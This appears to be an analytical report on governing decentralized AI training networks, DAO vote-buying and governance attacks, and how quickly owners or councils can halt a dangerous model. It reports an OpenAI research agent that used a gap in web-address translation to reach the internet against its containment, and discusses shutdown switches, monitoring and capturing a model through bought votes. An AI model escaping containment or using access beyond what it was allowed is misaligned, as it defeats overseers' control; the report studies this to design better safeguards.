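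Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the price of a takeover for 88 subnets. The median was 3,915 TAO, or about $1.35 million at the March price. Five subnets would have cost less than 1,000 TAO each, while 21 others had too few tokens for sale to allow a takeover. Existing owners have a large advantage because their locked tokens count immediately, while a challenger's tokens take about 43 days to gain most of their weight and are publicly visible during that time. In August, the owner was ahead on every subnet old enough to be at risk. But this advantage does not protect a subnet whose owner has lost interest or wants to sell.

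### Stopping the chain

At 19:06 UTC on 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying Bittensor users' wallets. The Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26 and halted all transactions at 19:41 by putting the validators behind a firewall. The thief took about $8 million in TAO, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), which draws on the Foundation's own account.

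The Foundation halted the network 35 minutes after the theft began, without waiting for a vote. Few companies could have done much better. Its monitoring was less impressive, since the thief had stolen private keys through a malicious version of Bittensor's software that users had downloaded in late May, about five weeks earlier.

But the Foundation stopped only the ledger. Nobody could move TAO or collect new pay, and the chain was still down about 35 hours after its last transaction. Models on Bittensor run on the miners' own machines, and halting the chain does not switch those machines off. A miner who works only for tokens would soon stop paying for electricity, but someone who wanted the model for another purpose, such as hacking, could keep running it.

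### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent developers, had used the network to train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. He called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and making changes without anyone's consent (The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026)). TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

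Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold large amounts of tokens to pressure the company.

Steeves replied the next day in a post that The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) goes through point by point. He wrote that he could not suspend the payments. He had sold some tokens in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, the subnets were not running, and this affected their payments as any other sale would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and wrote that he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

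On the token sales, the two men disagree mainly about size and motive. Even if Steeves is right about both, the episode shows that when developers' pay depends on market prices, a large holder needs no special powers to reduce a team's income and can do it by selling. In an ordinary company, engineers who anger a major investor do not take a pay cut when he sells his shares. A team paid in this way that wanted to delay a release for safety reasons might have to worry that investors who wanted the release would sell.

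Steeves did not address the claim that he controls the Triumvirate. Bittensor's own documentation supports part of Dare's case by confirming that three Foundation keys control upgrades and that token holders cannot vote on them. It does not show that Steeves directs the keyholders.

The members of another token project, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, fell out over who was entitled to a large reserve of tokens, not over the safety of any model. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol had agreed in 2024 to merge their tokens, but Ocean's foundation left the alliance in October 2025. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of converting and selling tokens meant for its community, which Ocean denied.

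### Where would a safety test fit in?

Frontier developers test their models before release and train them to refuse some requests. On Bittensor, such a test would fit naturally in a subnet's scoring rules. The subnet's owner could tell validators to give a zero to any miner whose model helps with an attack, and miners would then lose money by offering such a model. The owner decides whether to do this, and earns more when the subnet's token is popular.

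*Bittensor Protocol* describes how the network reduces the rewards of validators whose scores depart from the consensus. This discourages laziness and favouritism, but a validator who notices a danger that the others have missed, and scores accordingly, would probably lose rewards too.

The network as a whole could put pressure on subnets by cutting off their funding. In May, Steeves presented plans that included letting the proposers vote to stop new TAO from going to subnets that are clearly abusing the system. This could become a useful sanction if "abuse" included reckless AI development. The release summaries from July to November 2026 mostly cover payments, trading, wallets and software tools, with no mention of tests for dangerous capabilities, though individual subnets may have their own rules.

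Long writes that changes to a protocol model would have to meet "agreed-upon standards of safety, alignment, and responsible use". He does not explain who would agree on them, or what would happen if a test found a serious danger after the contributors had paid for the training. He relies heavily on transparency, claiming that it would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour because everyone would know the training data and methods. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI knows how it trained its own agents and still failed to notice that they had accessed government websites.

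### How far are these projects from the frontier?

Training over the internet is difficult because the computers must keep exchanging updates. With a home connection and the simplest method, training a model of 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Researchers have found ways to let each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, and to compress what it sends. These methods waste some computation but make large runs possible.

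The largest decentralized training runs that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. One of these runs trained Pluralis's model, which had only 8 billion weights. The largest active network, Covenant's, was still training its 72-billion-weight model on Bittensor and was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

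Covenant finished the model a few months later. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training run as substantially larger than any earlier one over the internet, and the model as broadly competitive with models of similar size that companies and research groups had trained in data centres. Anyone could contribute computing power, whereas earlier projects had used lists of approved participants. Models of this size, about 70 billion weights, are far below the frontier. Even a run ten times larger than any in Epoch AI's count would have taken only about a hundredth of the computing power used to train Grok 4.

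Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would be as large as frontier runs after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers can find enough hardware to catch up this decade.

Long is much more optimistic, because people built the huge Bitcoin network to earn token rewards. Its machines used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models. Epoch AI estimated that what they cost, about $30 billion, would pay for a single gigawatt-scale AI site. That was still enough for a frontier training run at the end of 2025, so funding one with tokens is not an absurd idea, but AI tokens would have to attract as much hardware investment as Bitcoin did.

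Token holders are therefore unlikely to control the world's most capable model before 2030, but they could control a dangerous one sooner. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could train a GPT-4-scale model in 100 days. A subnet can also run models that others have trained, which takes far less computing power than training them.

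Governments would have trouble overseeing either activity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are a convenient point of control because they are easy to find and belong to a few companies. Rules that rely on inspecting those sites would miss a model trained on thousands of small machines. For Bittensor, regulators could at least approach the holders of the three keys. If Steeves dissolves the Foundation as he plans, regulators will lose that point of contact too.

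## Who holds the votes in token-governed organisations, and can the votes be bought?

Bittensor's token holders have no formal vote, so it offers little evidence about how well token voting works. Many other DAOs do let token holders vote. Most of these run financial services on a blockchain, such as Uniswap, for trading tokens, and Compound, for lending and borrowing them. Because a blockchain publicly records who owns the tokens, researchers can measure power in these organisations more precisely than in most companies. They have found that a handful of voters usually decide the outcome. Outsiders have also bought, borrowed or rented votes, sometimes enough to take millions of dollars.

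### How few voters it takes

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected the votes on about 450 proposals at four large DAOs up to December 2022. The three or four largest voters on a proposal usually cast half of the votes between them.

| DAO | Service | Proposals | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | Lending | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
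| Compound | Lending | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | Earning rewards on pooled tokens | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | Token exchange | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |

Uniswap had over a hundred times as many voters as Lido, but its voting power was hardly more dispersed. These figures may overstate how many people took part, because they count blockchain addresses and one person can use several.

Turnout is just as low elsewhere. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found that holders cast 5% of all tokens on average across the last five votes in each of 26 DAOs of various sizes. Curve, an exchange that pays holders who lock up their tokens, was an exception at 47%.

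Insiders cast a majority of the votes in some DAOs, but not in most. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) studied 872 DAOs that used Snapshot, a website for free voting outside the blockchain. It defined "contributors" as the projects' owners, administrators and developers. In the median DAO, contributors cast only 4.26% of the votes, but in 66 DAOs (7.54%) they cast a majority on average. This count includes contributors to other DAOs. Contributors voting on their own project decided at least one proposal by themselves in 178 DAOs. The true numbers are probably higher, because not every contributor could be identified.

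Kitzler and colleagues also tested whether voters acquired tokens in time to change results. For 8,116 proposals, they kept each voter's choice fixed and recalculated the result using voters' token holdings on each of the previous 100 days. The winning option changed at least once in 1,202 cases (14.81%), and changes became more common as the vote approached. Last-minute buying would explain this pattern, although some voters may have acquired tokens for other reasons.

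### Why the votes collect in a few hands

The rules that DAOs adopt to make voting safer or easier can concentrate voting power. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the software of 48 DAOs with large treasuries and how their tokens were distributed in September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

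In 36 of the 48 DAOs, holders must register before they can vote. Registration helps a DAO exclude tokens that nobody should vote with, such as those in its own treasury. But on average, holders had registered only 21% of eligible tokens. Many of the rest were in exchange accounts or lending pools, which usually cannot or do not register. In 14 DAOs, these accounts and pools held more tokens than all the registered voters.

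Fifteen DAOs require staking, which here means that voters must lock up their tokens for a period. Curve and two smaller DAOs let holders lock their tokens for up to four years, and a longer lock brings more votes and more profit. Few people want to wait four years to sell, so companies offer to lock the tokens for them. The company keeps the votes, and the customer gets a freely tradable substitute token that pays most of the profit, much like the voteless P shares in the earlier example. One such company, Convex, has 53% of the votes at Curve, and other such companies have 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

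Delegation also has mixed results. Token holders can assign their votes to a delegate while keeping their tokens, and can take the votes back if they are unhappy. This lets busy holders take part indirectly. But in a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the top ten delegates had a share of the votes at least five percentage points larger than the top ten direct voters would have had. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the difference was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, the difference was negligible.

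In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) partly attribute the concentration of votes among a few delegates to website design. Tally, a popular site for choosing delegates, can rank them by how many votes they already have, so the best-known delegates attract still more. They read forum discussions from 14 DAOs but measured the concentration of votes in only five. Half of the delegated votes belonged to 16 delegates at Uniswap, 13 at Compound and one at ENS, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses.

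The ENS figure may be less alarming than it seems. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues counted 17 delegates who together held half the votes. Pahari and colleagues report that ENS has since allowed tokens from its own treasury to be registered for voting, and they cite an announcement about a veto account. If that account is the dominant delegate, its votes are meant to block hostile proposals.

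Early investors can also keep influence by choosing the delegates who cast their votes. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) describes a network of Uniswap delegates who are affiliated with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and tend to vote as it does. A small token holder may pick a delegate who seems independent and unknowingly strengthen a16z.

But a16z cannot always rely on these delegates. In February 2023, Uniswap voted on expanding to another blockchain and using a company called Wormhole to relay its decisions there. Falk and colleagues report that a16z, which had invested in a Wormhole competitor, voted no. Several of a16z's delegates, mostly university blockchain clubs, voted yes, and the proposal passed.

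### The price of control

Low turnout makes control cheaper. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens worth $10 each, and the holders of 10 million usually vote. A newcomer with 10,000,001 tokens can pass a proposal even if all of those holders oppose it. Tokens worth about $100 million are then enough to control an organisation worth $1 billion.

He needs even fewer if the existing voters disagree. If they hold a share t of all tokens, and a fraction a of their votes goes against the proposal, the newcomer needs a share larger than

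t × (2a − 1).

If t is 10% and a is 60%, this is only 2%, because he has to close the gap between opponents and supporters.

Renting votes is far cheaper than buying them. The table compares three ways to get 10,000,001 votes. It uses an assumed interest rate of 10% a year for borrowed tokens. For rented votes, it uses the price a buyer paid in 2025 on a network called Arbitrum, about 0.15% of the tokens' value.

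| Method | Money tied up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tokens and selling them after the vote | $100 million | Trading fees, plus any fall in the price |
| Borrowing the tokens for one day | At least $100 million in collateral | About $27,000 in interest |
| Renting only the votes | None | About $154,000 |

Falk and colleagues calculated that buying enough tokens to reverse most votes at the four large DAOs would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker can buy votes at such prices only if enough tokens are for sale. Feichtinger and colleagues found that only two of their 26 DAOs had enough tokens for sale on Uniswap to match their average turnout. But that comparison leaves out company-run exchanges such as Binance, which sell many more tokens, and an attacker can also buy gradually.

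A small holder has little reason to refuse an offer for her votes. Suppose her tokens are worth $1,000 and a hostile proposal would make them worthless, but her votes have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result. Selling her votes costs her one cent on average, so she gains by accepting a dollar. But if every holder reasons this way, the proposal passes and all their tokens become worthless. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder. They add that delegates may be even cheaper to bribe, because they do not own most of the tokens they vote with. But a delegate who uses his real name risks damage to his reputation and possibly prosecution.

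### Borrowed votes and a disguised proposal

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a steady price. Beanstalk's emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect immediately. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used that rule with a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction fails.

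Feichtinger and colleagues recount how the loan gave the attacker two-thirds of the votes for one transaction, which was enough to use an emergency rule meant to let Beanstalk's holders act fast. The attacker passed a proposal that was presented as a donation to Ukraine but took Beanstalk's assets. The attack did about $182 million of damage and earned the attacker about $76 million.

Honest voters unknowingly helped an attacker at Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In May 2023, the attacker bought some of its TORN tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the token holders had already accepted. The holders accepted this one too, without noticing an extra instruction that let the attacker delete the proposal's code after the vote. The attacker deleted it, put malicious code in its place and withdrew TORN tokens from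 the governance system.

Voters can also fail to notice that their votes have been recorded wrongly. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a bug in the voting site Tally turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed a result, but it went undetected for more than three months because the site displayed transactions in a form that few users could read.

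### Four months of buying at Compound

A group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known only as Humpy, wanted Compound to put about 5% of its COMP tokens into an investment product the group had designed. Humpy had already faced accusations of similar attacks on two other DAOs, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack*. The group's first attempt failed in May 2024 after members pointed out suspicious circumstances, and a second got too few votes, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024).

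Proposal 289, the third attempt, went to a vote on 25 July. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues later traced the votes on the blockchain (*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 2026). Over the previous four months, 29 addresses had collected about 564,000 COMP, nearly all of it from four exchanges. The group borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Forum members suspected that it had about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real total.

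The group cast 82% of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes of a three-day vote. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Only 57 addresses voted (Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*).

Compound had 10 million COMP tokens in total, so the group won with 6.8% of them against opponents who had 6.3%. The amount at stake was 499,000 COMP, or about $24 million. This was 5% of all COMP, not 5% of Compound's treasury as some press reports said.

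Some of Compound's defences did not help. Compound required at least 400,000 votes in favour, which the group could supply by itself. It also fixed everyone's voting power before voting began, so opponents who saw the late surge could not gain votes by buying or activating more tokens. They had to rely on other eligible holders voting on a Sunday evening.

The usual deterrent to buying votes is that an attack lowers the price of the attacker's own tokens. COMP fell 6.7% after the vote. At about $48 a token, the fall would have cost the group roughly $1.8 million on the tokens it had bought, which is small compared with $24 million.

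Humpy denied that the group was trying to steal money, and the group had broken no voting rules. Within days he agreed to drop the proposal in exchange for a new one that would pay 30% of Compound's reserves to people who staked COMP, including his group (blocmates' *Compound governance attack whale agrees to revoke proposal*). Compound's holders later voted to give someone the power to veto proposals.

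### Exchanges that vote with their customers' coins

People who buy tokens on an exchange often leave them there, and the exchange can then vote with them. Steem is a social media blockchain whose token holders elect its operators. In February 2020, the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that ran Steem's main website, which also owned many Steem tokens. The operators feared that he would use the tokens to take over, so they froze the tokens. Major exchanges then helped replace the operators by voting with their customers' tokens. Kitzler and colleagues cite reports that the exchanges colluded. Many users left Steem for Hive, a copy of the blockchain.

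Later episodes suggest that the danger remains. Binance, the world's largest exchange, assigned itself the votes of its customers' Uniswap tokens in October 2022. After a public outcry, it called this a mistake and gave up the votes. Binance also holds the largest stake in Lido, which does not require registration, and Pahari and colleagues think this stake is big enough to guarantee the result of a vote. The customers, who would bear any loss, may not know a vote is taking place.

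Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should pass the votes back to their customers, as many stockbrokers now do. That would spread power more widely only if customers voted, and most token holders do not.

### A market for votes on Arbitrum

On Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum users, a company called LobbyFi openly sells votes. Holders of the ARB token assign their votes to LobbyFi in return for a share of the proceeds. In April 2025, a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million (CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*).

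The buyer used the votes to support Joseph Schiarizzi for a committee that oversees spending and transparency. Twelve candidates competed for three seats. According to a delegate's analysis in *DAO Discussion*, a debate on Arbitrum's forum, the bought votes lifted him into the top five but did not win him a seat. They could have been decisive if the committee had had five seats.

Many delegates in that debate opposed a ban. Some argued that ARB holders had a right to do what they liked with their votes, and others expected the trade to continue in secret. LobbyFi at least revealed who was buying. Researchers have already built prototypes of "dark DAOs", in which people could trade votes without anyone else detecting it. One proposal was to limit how many votes a voter could give to one candidate, but a buyer could evade the limit by using several addresses.

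Later that year, the security company blockful spent 1.4 ether on votes for its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council. This emergency council has twelve members, and any nine can immediately change the network's software or veto a proposal. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company described the purchase as a test and promised to resign if it won. Voters in this election could not change their votes, so only delegates who had not yet voted could respond. They supported other candidates and kept blockful out.

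Critics complained that the company had endangered Arbitrum's reputation to prove a known weakness. One council seat would not have let blockful block anything, since blocking takes four members. But blockful estimated that 30 million ARB, worth about $8.5 million, would guarantee a seat, and that Binance held over 800 million ARB. LobbyFi had only about 20 million votes to rent out, so the shortage of votes protected the council more than their price did.

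### What the defences cost

Beanstalk could have stopped the flash-loan attack by taking a snapshot, a record of everyone's voting power at a moment before the voting begins. A borrower who has to repay within one transaction cannot still hold the tokens when the voting opens. Even a delay of one block, about 12 seconds, is enough to stop such a borrower, but it does not give honest holders time to activate unused tokens, so Feichtinger and colleagues recommend a longer one. After the snapshot, however, nobody can bring in new votes to resist an attack.

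A timelock is a compulsory delay between a proposal passing and taking effect. During the delay, users can withdraw their money and someone with a veto can cancel the proposal, but an urgent repair is delayed for as long as an attempted theft. Of the 24 DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues that voted directly on the blockchain, nine had no timelock, and the others had timelocks of one to three days.

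Quorums, which set a minimum number of votes, stop an attacker from passing a proposal when almost nobody is paying attention. They also block ordinary proposals when turnout is low, so organisations face pressure to lower them. Arbitrum lowered its quorum twice in 2025. A quorum also does little to stop an attacker who can meet it alone, as the Golden Boys did.

Some DAOs have rules against last-minute voting. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day of voting, while Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if it reaches quorum late. Either rule might well have protected Compound, but it would also have slowed its decisions.

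Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs that require staking had suffered an attack by someone who bought tokens. Staking would force an attacker to keep the tokens while their price fell. But staking also gave Convex and similar companies their large share of the votes, so a DAO that uses it to protect itself from outside buyers may become dependent on a few intermediaries.

The best evidence is about vetoes. Pahari and colleagues counted ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to pass a hostile proposal. Five failed, and in all five a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but did not use it, and the attack succeeded. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had nobody with this power. Seven, including Uniswap, shared all three of Compound's weaknesses: new buyers could vote immediately, last-minute votes counted in full,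 and nobody could cancel the result.

A veto lets a few people overrule the majority, which is what a DAO is supposed to avoid. At Venus, another lending service, most of the votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. A veto holder could also block a proposal for selfish reasons, and, as with any small council, an attacker would need to influence only a few people.

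Identity checks would let a DAO give each person one vote. They are also necessary for quadratic voting, in which voting power is the square root of the number of tokens held. A holder with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes, but could get 1,000 by secretly dividing the tokens among 100 addresses with 10 votes each. Optimism, another network for Ethereum users, has tried a compromise with two houses, one in which votes depend on tokens and one in which each person has one vote.

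However, identity checks discourage people from taking part. Goldfinch, a lending service that verifies voters' identities, had only 0.43% of its tokens registered. One person, one vote also does not stop people from selling their votes, though it makes buying a majority harder because the buyer has to deal with many people.

### What a captor would gain at an AI developer

No DAO yet controls a frontier model. The attackers in these cases wanted money or a seat on a committee, and their victims could sometimes undo the damage. Compound's holders bargained with Humpy after losing the vote. When a thief took about $50 million from an early investment fund called The DAO in 2016, most Ethereum users switched to a version of the blockchain in which the thief did not have the money.

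A DAO that owned an AI model might have no such remedy. If an attacker won one vote that released the model's weights, he could copy them within hours, and no later vote would delete his copy. Steem's users could escape to Hive, but owners who left with a copy of a dangerous model would only create a second one. Feichtinger and colleagues note that splitting a DAO may not work when it governs more than a pool of money.

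The financial deterrent could also be weaker for an AI model than for a financial DAO. An attacker who buys $100 million of tokens and causes their price to halve loses $50 million. In a financial DAO, both the attacker and the defenders can look up the contents of the treasury and see whether the attack is worthwhile. An AI model has no public price to compare with the loss. A government that would otherwise have to spend $500 million to train a similar model might accept a $50 million loss to get this one, and a group that wanted to misuse the model might not care about the token price.

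Companies with a controlling founder are better protected against this danger. Investors can borrow votes in ordinary listed companies too, but they cannot outvote a founder who keeps a majority. This protection does not help if the founder misuses the model.

The most promising defence is to limit what a vote can do, for example by letting token holders elect a safety board but never order a transfer of the weights. In the network that Long proposes, nobody could extract a usable copy of the weights, so an attacker who captured the network would control the model's future training and use but could not take the model away. Both arrangements make votes less valuable to an attacker, but with a safety board, the attacker may instead target the people who hold the keys to the servers.

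The rules could also make it harder to release a model than to pause one. If a release required approval from the holders of most of the tokens in existence, an attacker could not exploit low turnout, but at today's turnout the owners could hardly ever approve a release. A pause might require only 5% of the tokens. In the DAO with 100 million tokens, a competitor could then spend about $77,000 to rent enough votes to delay a harmless model, but the owners could later vote to resume work.

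## How fast can dispersed owners stop something dangerous?

Making it easier for owners to approve a pause than a release helps only if the pause comes in time. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how little time they may have.

### The pace at OpenAI

On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent was working on a training task that involved looking things up. OpenAI had meant to keep it off the internet, but the agent used a gap in the system that translates web addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

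OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its research models, which it lists among its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. Compound's three-day voting period is about 7,400 times as long. The output also stops if Control Room breaks down. The halt does not depend on whether individual researchers built a stop function into their programs, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The delay occurs because computers briefly store their permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

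People still have to decide to use the switch. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If everything works, a dangerous run should therefore be paused within about an hour of detection.

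Restarting took much longer. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the escape and added barriers. It decided not to continue training the escaped model. A two-week pause in August had covered one kind of training, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when that pause was announced.

No shareholder voted on any of this. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises. These groups are small and can act only on what they detect, so a 35-second switch does not help against an agent that nobody has noticed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's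 internal system.

### Four emergencies on blockchains

Token-governed bodies have also faced emergencies, mostly thefts. Ethereum's users took 33 days to reverse the theft from The DAO on 17 June 2016. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to an account from which investors could withdraw it. A quicker plan to block the thief's transactions was abandoned in late June, when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network. Users had time to argue only because The DAO's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the money for about a month. Meanwhile, a few volunteers exploited the same flaw as the thief to take most of the remaining ether before another thief could.

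Compound, by contrast, could not quickly stop a faulty software update in 2021. The update, which its token holders had approved, began paying some users far too many COMP tokens at the end of September. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody could switch the payments off. Any change took seven days: two before voting opened, three of voting and a two-day timelock. On 3 October, during the wait, someone triggered a routine transfer that sent tens of millions of dollars more in COMP to the faulty program. A total of about $160 million was at risk, though some users returned what they had received.

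The response was much faster on Sui, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Within hours, Sui's validators, the hundred or so organisations that process its transactions, began refusing transactions from the thief's addresses. This froze about $160 million, but the thief had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum. Validators with just over one-third of the stake can block a transaction on Sui, because it needs approval from validators with two-thirds. Returning the frozen money required a software change, which the validators and the people who had staked tokens with them approved in a vote that ended on 29 May.

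Arbitrum's Security Council can act immediately if nine of its twelve members agree, and it used its emergency powers twice in October 2026. On 2 October, fearing attacks by AI, it blocked people from activating new Stylus programs but left existing ones running (채 (2026), in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*). This is closer to an AI safety decision than the other cases are, because the council acted on a risk before anyone had lost money.

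The second occasion followed a huge theft from Binance on 29 October (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). The next day, the council seized 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB. It temporarily changed a contract so that it could move the coins without the thief's private key (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026). At prices a few days later, the coins were worth about $30.7 million, consistent with the $30 million reported in Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026).

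The council froze far less than Tether and Circle, two companies that issue stablecoins and can freeze them in anyone's account. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), stablecoin issuers blacklisted the thief's balances within an hour. The companies and the council together froze $2.8 billion, about 44% of the $6.43 billion stolen, and the council froze about 1% of that $2.8 billion.

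Arbitrum's token holders then had to decide whether to give the seized coins to Binance. By early December, more than a month after the seizure, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, just over the 150 million needed for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The delay inconvenienced Binance but was not dangerous, since the thief could no longer move the coins.

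| Emergency | Who responded | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO theft, 2016 | Most of the Ethereum network | 33 days |
| Compound's faulty payout, 2021 | Token holders, by vote | About a week |
| Bittensor theft, 2024 | The Opentensor Foundation | 35 minutes |
| Cetus theft on Sui, 2025 | About a hundred validators | Hours |
| OpenAI agent's escape, 2026 | OpenAI employees | Just under 3 hours |
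| Binance theft, 2026 | Tether and Circle | Within an hour |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Arbitrum's Security Council | By the next day |

The quick responses all came from small groups that already had the authority to act. Seven well-known cases cannot prove a general law, and the slowest response also involved the hardest task, rewriting a ledger rather than freezing an account. But the rules explain more of the difference in speed than the number of owners does. Compound usually had fewer voters than Sui has validators, but a compulsory wait slowed it down. Sui's validators each began refusing the thief's transactions without having to vote first.

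A vote can also be quick. Pahari and colleagues describe how Maker, which issues a stablecoin, uses continuous voting, in which a proposal passes as soon as it has more votes than the current leader. A few large holders could approve an emergency measure within minutes, but without other safeguards, a hostile buyer could act just as fast. Of the 48 DAOs in their study, 11 delay the start of voting by one to seven days, partly to give other holders time to react to such a buyer.

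### How reliable is a council?

An emergency council is quick only if enough of its members answer the phone. In a k-of-n council, any k of the n members can act together. Each member usually holds a separate cryptographic key, and the software carries out an instruction only after k keys have signed it. If each member is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are available is

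P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. For a council of twelve, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each member is available and willing | Nine or more of twelve | Three or more of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 79% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.56 | 15% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 98% |

At p = 0.8, a council that needs nine members fails to assemble about one time in five, whereas one that needs three fails about once in 220,000. The 0.56 row assumes members are available 80% of the time and, when available, recognise a real danger 70% of the time. That row is probably more realistic for AI, where experts often disagree about whether a model is dangerous. At least nine members would then agree to stop a dangerous model only 15% of the time, but at least three would almost always agree.

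The very high percentages assume that members are available independently of one another, which is never quite true. They may all be asleep at the same hour or rely on the same messaging service. If a common failure makes everyone unreachable 2% of the time, no threshold can raise the council's reliability above 98%. Choosing members from different time zones and giving them a second way to communicate may then help more than adding members. The council also needs a switch that works. In a network like the one Long proposes, where contributors run the model on their own machines, a council could decide in minutes and still have no way to shut the model down.

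Arbitrum's council needs nine members to act, whether it is freezing money or rewriting the software. For an AI developer, it would make more sense to let three members halt a model but require nine to restart it. If nine fail to assemble one day, the developer loses another day of work and they can try again. With p = 0.8 and a fresh attempt each day, they would fail three days in a row less than 1% of the time. An hour's delay in halting an agent that is breaking into other people's computers could do much more harm than a lost day of work.

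OpenAI already makes it easier to stop a run than to restart one. One unresolved alert is enough to stop a run, while the September restart took eleven days of investigation and repairs. But the same management controls both decisions. Dispersed owners could give someone else the power to restart, so that a chief executive under pressure to meet a release date could not simply overrule the people who had stopped the model.

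### False alarms and blackmail

Making it easier to halt a model also makes mistaken halts more common. If each member of a twelve-person council had a 2% chance in any week of wrongly wanting to stop a harmless model, letting any one member act alone would cause false halts in about 11 weeks of every year. Requiring two members to agree would reduce this to about one a year, and requiring three to about one every 12 years. Requiring three is therefore much better than requiring one, although a convincing false rumour could mislead several members at once.

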